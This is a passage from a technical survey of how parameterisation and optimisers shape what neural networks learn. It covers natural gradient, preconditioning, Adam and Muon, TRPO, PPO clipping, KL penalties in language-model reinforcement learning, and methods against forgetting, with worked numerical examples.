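The task favoured product models because the true classifier was sparse. More layers did not always help. The four-layer product model did only about as well as direct training, perhaps because two million steps were too few for its bias to take effect.

In matrix completion with squared error, the Fisher matrix for the entries is a multiple of the identity, so the natural gradient acts like gradient descent on the entries. It changes only the known entries, however many factors the parameterisation has. In the 2 × 2 example, the missing entry stays at its initial value. The proof requires infinitesimal steps and a Jacobian of full rank, but experiments with finite steps gave consistent results. On matrices of rank 5, an extensive search over settings found none in which the natural gradient made useful predictions.

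The parameterisation also affects the starting point, because a product of many random matrices is already close to low rank. To separate this effect from that of the training path, Kerekes and colleagues started two- and three-layer models from products of random matrices that imitated the starting points of deeper models. This made almost no difference to the results, so in these linear models the bias came mainly from the training path.

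Kerekes and colleagues do not conclude that the natural gradient generalises badly as a rule. Its bias may suit other problems better, and other metrics may have different biases.

### Small parameters or small functions

Amari, Ba and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?*, identify when the natural gradient's bias helps. They analyse linear regression with more coefficients than examples, starting from zero and multiplying each gradient by a fixed matrix P. Training ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of θᵀP⁻¹θ:

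- For gradient descent, P is the identity, so training finds the fit with the smallest parameter norm.
- For the natural gradient with the population Fisher matrix, which averages over the whole input distribution, the quantity is θᵀFθ. This is the average squared output, so training finds the fit with the smallest function norm.

The function norm does not refer to the parameters, so this preference can survive when the dependence on the parameterisation is gone.

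The earlier model f(x) = a + bx shows the difference. Suppose the only training example has x = 1 and target 1, but inputs are generally −10 or 10 with equal probability. Gradient descent ends at the line 0.5 + 0.5x, while the natural gradient ends at about 0.99 + 0.01x. The natural gradient's solution has a larger Euclidean parameter norm, but its outputs at −10 and 10 are much smaller in magnitude.

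Which line predicts better depends on where the target came from. The average squared errors at −10 and 10 are:

| Source of error | Gradient descent | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise with variance 1 | 25.3 | 0.99 |
| True intercept and slope both have variance 1 | 50.5 | 99 |
| True intercept has variance 1, true slope 0.01 | 25.5 | 1.0 |

Amari and colleagues prove more generally that, for large problems, the natural gradient has the smallest error from label noise among a broad class of preconditioners. Without noise, gradient descent does better if the true coefficients are all of similar size, and the natural gradient does better if the true function relies mostly on features that vary little. Misspecification, where the model cannot represent the true function, acts like additional label noise and so favours the natural gradient. Damping gives intermediate solutions that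 can do better than either method, but the best amount depends on the noise and the true function, which are usually unknown.

Amari and colleagues found the same trends in small neural networks. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on the outputs of another network and estimated the Fisher matrix from 100,000 unlabelled images. As they added noise to the labels, both gradient descent and the natural gradient got worse, but gradient descent got worse faster. The natural gradient also did better when the network that supplied the labels was too complex for the two-layer network to imitate.

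These advantages require the population Fisher matrix. The sample Fisher matrix averages over the training inputs alone. In least-squares regression, natural gradient descent using the sample matrix, with damping or the pseudo-inverse, takes a different path from gradient descent but reaches the same solution, because every step is a linear combination of the training inputs.

This makes the chance-level accuracy in Kerekes and colleagues' test harder to interpret. They prove that, with the pseudo-inverse, a linear classifier approaches the direction of the least-squares fit with the smallest parameter norm. With 500 examples of the kind they used, that fit should classify about 66% of new examples correctly. Their runs therefore probably ended at another fit that the theorems allow, or had not converged. The test may overstate how much accuracy is lost when the path no longer depends on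 the parameterisation.

### The share of parameter space

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that inductive bias depends mainly on how much of parameter space each function occupies, and that the optimiser plays a minor role. If one draws the parameters at random from some distribution, the probability of getting the function f is P(f). On their account, training should usually find the functions with the largest P(f) among those that fit the training data.

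To test this, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each function appeared. Two networks counted as the same function if they gave the same labels on a set of test examples. They then compared these counts with each function's probability under random sampling, which they estimated with Gaussian processes, a standard approximation for very wide networks.

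The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for several architectures and datasets, including handwritten digits and film reviews. The sampling probabilities of functions that fitted the data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the most probable functions were simple and had low error. Using Adam or other variants of gradient descent changed the results only slightly. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, had reported similar agreement for two variants of stochastic gradient descent.

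These tests covered binary classification, and in most of them training stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly. They show that similar optimisers lead to similar functions under those conditions, but not that every training method would do so.

Later evidence conflicts. One can test the idea directly by drawing random weights until some fit the data, a method called guess and check. Chiang and colleagues found that this generalised about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein pointed to confounding factors in that comparison and found that guess and check generalised worse, especially in wide networks.

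Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, prove that guess and check, which draws random weights until they fit the data, can either fail or succeed in matrix factorisation. As the factors get wider, the entries of a random product become almost independent. Fitting the known entries then gives no information about the missing ones, and guess and check does no better than chance. As the number of factors grows, a random product comes close to rank 1, and guess and check succeeds if the true matrix also has rank 1. In their experiments, gradient descent worked well in both cases. The theorem on width covers linear networks and some nonlinear ones, while the theorem on depth covers only linear networks with normalised weights.

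The share of parameter space that a solution occupies also depends on the parameterisation. Suppose a model gives an outcome probability p. If we draw p evenly between 0 and 1, it exceeds 0.9 in 10% of cases. If we instead draw the log-odds from a standard Gaussian, p exceeds 0.9 in 1.4% of cases, and if the Gaussian has standard deviation 10, in 41%. Random sampling also favours small coefficients in a product model, because the product of two standard Gaussian weights lies between −0.1 and 0.1 about 22% of the time, compared with about 8% for a single weight. Converting the distribution along with the parameters would keep every share the same, but people normally draw whichever weights they use from a simple distribution.

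Mingard and colleagues say that the exact distribution has little effect on P(f) for reasonable choices, at least in ReLU networks. P(f) still depends on the map from parameters to functions, as their account requires. Both accounts therefore attribute inductive bias to the parameterisation, but they disagree about whether it acts through the share of parameter space each function occupies or through the path taken in training. In deep matrix factorisation, using the natural gradient changes the path but not the random starting point, and the preference for low rank disappears. This supports the training-path explanation, but only in a linear model.

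### Whether Adam and Muon find different solutions

A clean test in transformers would be to train the same model to the same loss with different optimisers, then check whether the resulting predictions differ more than they do between runs that differ only in random seed. Benchmarks such as Khona and colleagues' don't test this cleanly, because their AdamW and Muon models also differed in training loss. Work from 2026 studies the question using theorems, small experiments and comparisons of weights.

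In a toy linear regression, *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that sign descent (a simplified Adam) finds the exact fit whose largest entry is smallest, while Muon finds the one with the smallest spectral norm. For example, with features (2, 1) and target 1, sign descent from zero moves both coefficients equally and ends at (0.33, 0.33). Gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.2), and Muon does too if the two coefficients form a single row. A product model with tiny initial weights ends near (0.5, 0) under gradient descent.

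*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends similar results for classification from linear models to smooth networks in which scaling all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. With a decaying learning rate and without its small stability constant, Adam tends towards the largest margin relative to the size of the largest weight. Versions of Muon that update some parameters with Adam or a sign-based method tend towards the largest margin relative to a mixture of norms.

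Weight decay also affects AdamW and Muon differently. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), AdamW, when it converges, limits the size of the largest weight, while Muon limits the spectral norm to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* also reports that the two optimisers produce differently structured weights in practice, and suggests that this is one reason fine-tuning can cause problems when it uses a different optimiser from pretraining. A difference in weight structure is weaker evidence than a difference in predictions would be.

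*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines the order in which models learn features. Stochastic gradient descent learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, much as larger singular values grow faster in matrix factorisation. The paper finds that Muon, whose updates have equal singular values, learns all features at the same rate. In a toy task that combined several types of data, a simplified Muon tended not to learn representations that generalised. Contrary to earlier suggestions, optimisers that learn simple features first could do better than others in a setting with spurious features, which predict the label in training but have no real connection to it.

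## Limiting how much a model's outputs change in one update

A function-space distance can also limit how much a model's behaviour changes in one update. This matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions. The model is a policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The policy's actions determine the data it learns from next, so one bad update can prevent it from collecting the data it needs to recover.

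### The natural policy gradient

Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, applied Amari's method to policies. A small game shows how it works. The player starts in a lobby, where staying pays 1 and ends the game. Moving leads to a vault, where staying pays 2 and leaving pays nothing. If p and q are the probabilities of staying in the lobby and in the vault, the expected return is

J = p + 2(1 − p)q.

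*Rank-1 Approximation of Inverse Fisher for Natural Policy Gradients* (Huo, Dash and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to compare methods. The best policy always moves to the vault and stays there, for a return of 2.

Let the parameters be the log-odds of staying in each room, and suppose p = 0.9 and q = 0.4, so the return is 0.98. Moving to the vault currently gives an average return of 2q = 0.8, so staying in the lobby is better by 0.2. In the vault, staying is better by 2.

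By the chain rule, the derivative of J for each room is the product of three numbers: how often games reach the room, the Fisher information of the choice there (0.09 in the lobby and 0.24 in the vault), and the gain from staying. Because Kakade's Fisher matrix weights states by visits, its entries are the product of the first two numbers. Dividing by them leaves only the gain:

| Room | Games that reach it | Gain from staying | Ordinary gradient | Natural policy gradient |
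|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 100% | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| Vault | 10% | 2 | 0.048 | 2 |

With η = 1, the natural policy gradient brings the return to about 1.9 in six steps, while the ordinary gradient needs roughly 70. A larger learning rate would reduce this difference, but the ordinary gradient would still slow down in states that the policy rarely visits or where it almost always picks the same action. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Müller and Montúfar prove that the difference between the optimal return and the policy's return shrinks exponentially under Kakade's metric if the gradients are exact and the steps infinitesimal. Earlier work on the ordinary gradient proves only a 1/t convergence rate.

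A very long natural step makes the policy choose the currently better action in each room almost every time. Kakade shows more generally that the natural gradient moves towards the best action by current estimates, not just a better one. But these estimates can be misleading. With η = 20, p rises to 0.998, and about one game in 500 reaches the vault, instead of one in 10. The same step brings q close to 1, so moving to the vault would now give a reward of 2. A batch of 100 games has about an 82% chance of containing no visit to the vault, and therefore no evidence of this reward.

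### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, analyse this kind of error. Their method, TRPO, estimates a new policy's return from the old policy's visits to each state and the old policy's value for each action. For new probabilities p′ and q′ in the game, the estimate is

L = 0.98 + 0.2(p′ − 0.9) + 0.2(q′ − 0.4).

L is highest at p′ = q′ = 1, where it equals 1.12. The true return there is 1, because the player never leaves the lobby. L exceeds the true return by exactly 2(p′ − p)(q′ − q). This error is a product of two changes, so it becomes negligible when the new policy stays close to the old one.

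Schulman and colleagues prove a general version:

true return ≥ L − C × (largest KL divergence in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

A reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, and ε is the largest magnitude of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average in that state. If each update maximises the right-hand side exactly, the return never falls. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε, and the resulting steps are too small to be useful. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a fixed limit δ on the KL divergence, and uses the average divergence over visited states instead of the largest.

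With a linear approximation of L and the usual quadratic approximation of the KL divergence, the best step is

d = √(2δ/(gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of L. This is a natural gradient step whose length comes from the KL limit instead of a learning rate. Both approximations can fail for a finite step, so TRPO then runs a line search. It recalculates L and the KL divergence on the collected data and shortens the step until L has improved and the divergence is within δ. If no step passes, the old policy stays in place, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains.

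In the game, ten of every eleven decisions take place in the lobby. With δ = 0.01, the formula multiplies the natural gradient by 0.47, which takes p to 0.908 and q to 0.631. The actual average KL divergence is 0.01025, slightly over the limit, so the line search shortens the step.

Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient at a fixed learning rate, using the best of the rates they tried. Both methods learned to balance a pole on a cart and make a simulated robot swim. With the fixed rate, the natural policy gradient never learned to hop or walk forward, whereas TRPO, with δ = 0.01, learned both. They could test a limit on the largest KL divergence only on the pole task, where learning was somewhat slower than with a limit on the average. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave a worst-case bound on how much an update under the average limit can reduce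 the return.

### Cheaper natural policy gradients

TRPO finds F⁻¹g by conjugate gradients, multiplying F by a vector about ten times per update. Schulman and colleagues computed these products on a tenth of the data, which kept the total computation for them close to that of one gradient. The computation still grows with the size of the policy and the batch.

Huo and colleagues avoid the repeated products. They estimate the Fisher matrix from a single action as λI + ssᵀ, where s is the gradient of that action's log-probability and λ is the damping. A rank-one formula gives the inverse directly, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. However, the policy gradient for one action is its advantage A times s, and the step works out as

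ηAs/(λ + ‖s‖²).

This update points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient. Over many actions, the method gives less weight to those with a long vector s, but it does not correct for interactions between parameters as the full Fisher matrix would.

For most experiments they replaced s with its average over 1,000 actions, which cut optimisation time by roughly 80%. The expected value of s under the policy is zero, for the same reason that the linear term is zero in the derivation of the Fisher matrix. The correction therefore tends to shrink towards zero as the batch grows, and the update approaches an ordinary gradient step.

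Their method had the highest final return on five of six simulated robot tasks, averaged over five runs. Some of the leads were small compared with the variation between runs. On the humanoid task, for example, it scored 4,625 ± 274 and plain gradient ascent 4,539 ± 171. On a simpler pendulum task, it scored −2,226 and conjugate gradients −190. These results support using the method as an optimiser on some tasks, but they are weak evidence that it follows the natural gradient.

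### Clipping and KL penalties

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) does without the Fisher matrix altogether. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, consider only the actions that the old policy took. For each one, r is its new probability divided by its old probability. PPO maximises the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where ε is now a small constant such as 0.2, and clip moves any value outside the range to the nearer end. If an action turned out well, raising its probability by more than 20% earns nothing extra. The same holds for lowering the probability of a bad action by more than 20%. An optimiser such as Adam then makes several passes over the data. The objective refers only to the policy, but Adam's path still depends on the parameterisation.

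Clipping scored 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. A KL penalty whose strength varied to hit a target divergence scored 0.74, and the best penalty of fixed strength scored 0.72. With no limit, the score was −0.39.

Clipping is much simpler than TRPO, but it does not limit KL divergence. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two examples for language models, where each action is a token. The KL divergences below treat all other tokens as a single outcome:

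| Change in the token's probability | Ratio r | Outside PPO's range? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | yes | 0.0095 |
| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.81 | no | 0.18 |

PPO clips the change that affects the distribution less and leaves the other unclipped. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the ratio as a noisy, single-sample proxy for the divergence.

The ratio can also leave the range, because updates for other actions can still change an action's probability after clipping removes that action's own contribution to the gradient. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that PPO does not strictly bound the ratio or the divergence. Colletti and Holzinger (2026) prove in *KLip-PPO* that the clipped objective has the same gradient as one with a KL penalty whose strength varies by sample and jumps at the edge of the range.

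Qi and colleagues replace the ratio test with an estimate of the divergence. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it was known to be able to solve. Training collapsed under methods without a limit, even at very small learning rates. With the divergence test, training stayed stable and accuracy on the problems became nearly perfect. The instability arose partly because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. This mismatch grew during training when there was no working limit.

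Language-model training often includes another KL penalty, which measures distance from the original model π₀ instead of the previous policy. The objective is the average reward minus β KL(π‖π₀). As Shenfeld and colleagues note, practitioners use the penalty to stabilise training and to discourage models from exploiting flaws in the reward, and it also reduces forgetting.

This penalty discourages drift over all of training but does not cap it. For a single prompt, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀e^(R/β), where R is the reward. Suppose one answer starts with probability 0.01 and has reward 1, and all others have reward 0. The best policy raises that answer's probability to 0.027 if β = 1 and to 0.996 if β = 0.1.

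### Protecting old tasks

Limits on change can also help a network learn a new task without losing an old one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains on the new task with the added penalty

(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* holds the weights after the old task, Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix on that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, this is the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence on the old task, without the interactions between weights.

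Those interactions matter in the two-weight network at (1, 6), where the diagonal entries are 36 and 1 for x = 1 and σ = 1. With λ = 1, the penalty is 22.5 for moving to (2, 3), where the network still computes 6x, but only 0.5 for moving to (1, 7), where it computes 7x. EWC can therefore block harmless changes that would help the network learn the new task.

Benjamin and colleagues penalise changes in the outputs directly. They store some old examples with the network's outputs on them, and penalise the L² distance between those outputs and the current ones. In their test, a network with two hidden layers of 400 units learned eight versions of the MNIST digit task in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They stored 1,024 examples, divided equally among the earlier tasks.

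After all eight tasks, a network trained with plain Adam had almost completely forgotten the first. The output penalty preserved accuracy on the first task better than EWC or retraining on the same stored examples. Synaptic Intelligence, which penalises changes to weights according to how much each contributed to reducing the loss, did better still. Benjamin and colleagues tuned the strength of their penalty but took the settings for EWC and Synaptic Intelligence from the original papers, so the comparison with EWC may favour their method. EWC also needed more memory here, because the extra numbers it stores take up as much space as 1,465 MNIST images.

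They turned the same idea into a learning rule for a single task. Hilbert-constrained gradient descent starts with an ordinary gradient step, measures how much that step would change the model's outputs on another batch, and corrects the step to reduce that change. With enough small corrections, it would approach a natural gradient step under the L² metric, but they usually made only one. On CIFAR-10, the rule did not beat stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate, and at a higher rate its test accuracy was only marginally better. On a task where a recurrent network read the pixels of each digit one at a time in shuffled order, the rule beat stochastic gradient descent but not Adam, though adding the correction to Adam improved Adam's performance.

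### Forgetting in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues, who found a link between forgetting and KL divergence, also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning left performance on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning to the same accuracy on the new task caused substantial forgetting.

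They attribute the difference to training on the model's own answers. Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, another with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the old one is log(1/0.4) = 0.92, the smallest possible for a distribution that is always correct. Supervised training on examples that all use the rarer answer would give a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3.

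Two experiments support this explanation. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like full reinforcement learning, so learning from mistakes was not the key difference. In the small image task, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used the correct labels closest to the original model in KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* also found less forgetting when supervised training used answers produced during reinforcement learning.

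The theory concerns KL(π‖π₀), but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀‖π). In the image task, the two predicted forgetting almost equally well, with R² values of 0.93 and 0.96 respectively. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on the new task damages old abilities, and they have not tested the relationship in the largest models.

### What a limit on average change allows

A function-space limit applies only to the inputs used to measure it. In the model f(x) = a + bx, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves f(1) unchanged but lowers f(101) by 100, so a limit measured only at x = 1 would allow this update. Inputs to a network share many weights, which may be why the KL divergence on a new task is at all informative about old ones. But the relationship is imprecise, as the weaker correlations in language models showed.

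Even among the chosen inputs, the policy can change a lot on rare ones while the average divergence stays small. The proposed TRPO step in the game had an average KL divergence of about 0.01, but the divergence was 0.0004 in the lobby and 0.109 in the vault. If the average is limited to δ, the divergence on an input that makes up a fraction f of the data can be as large as δ/f. With δ = 0.01 and f = 0.001, this limit is 10, which would allow the probability of an action that the policy always took to fall to about 0.00005.

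Qi and colleagues found that such rare changes can determine whether training succeeds. They took a method that normally collapsed and blocked only the updates on poorly rewarded answers where a token's probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, which were at most about 0.5% of the total, kept training stable. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

Small changes also accumulate. If a policy chooses an action with probability 0.5, about ten updates with a KL divergence of 0.01 each can raise this to 0.99. The divergence between the first and last policies is then 1.6, or 160 times the limit on one update. TRPO relies on this accumulation, and its simulated robots went from random movements to walking in 200 updates. A penalty on distance from the original model counteracts the drift, but it too is averaged over chosen prompts.

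Changes also add up within a single answer. If the KL divergence is 0.01 for each token, it is 10 for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues prove a version of the TRPO guarantee for language models, but it weakens roughly with the square of the answer's length. For 1,000 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a shift of 0.01 in total probability at each token, the guarantee allows the average reward to fall about 200 below its estimate, which is too loose to be useful.

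An update with a small KL divergence can also make an important change. Raising the probability of an action from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a divergence of only 0.0095, so a limit of 0.01 allows a single update to make a rare action 100 times as common, even if that action is disastrous.
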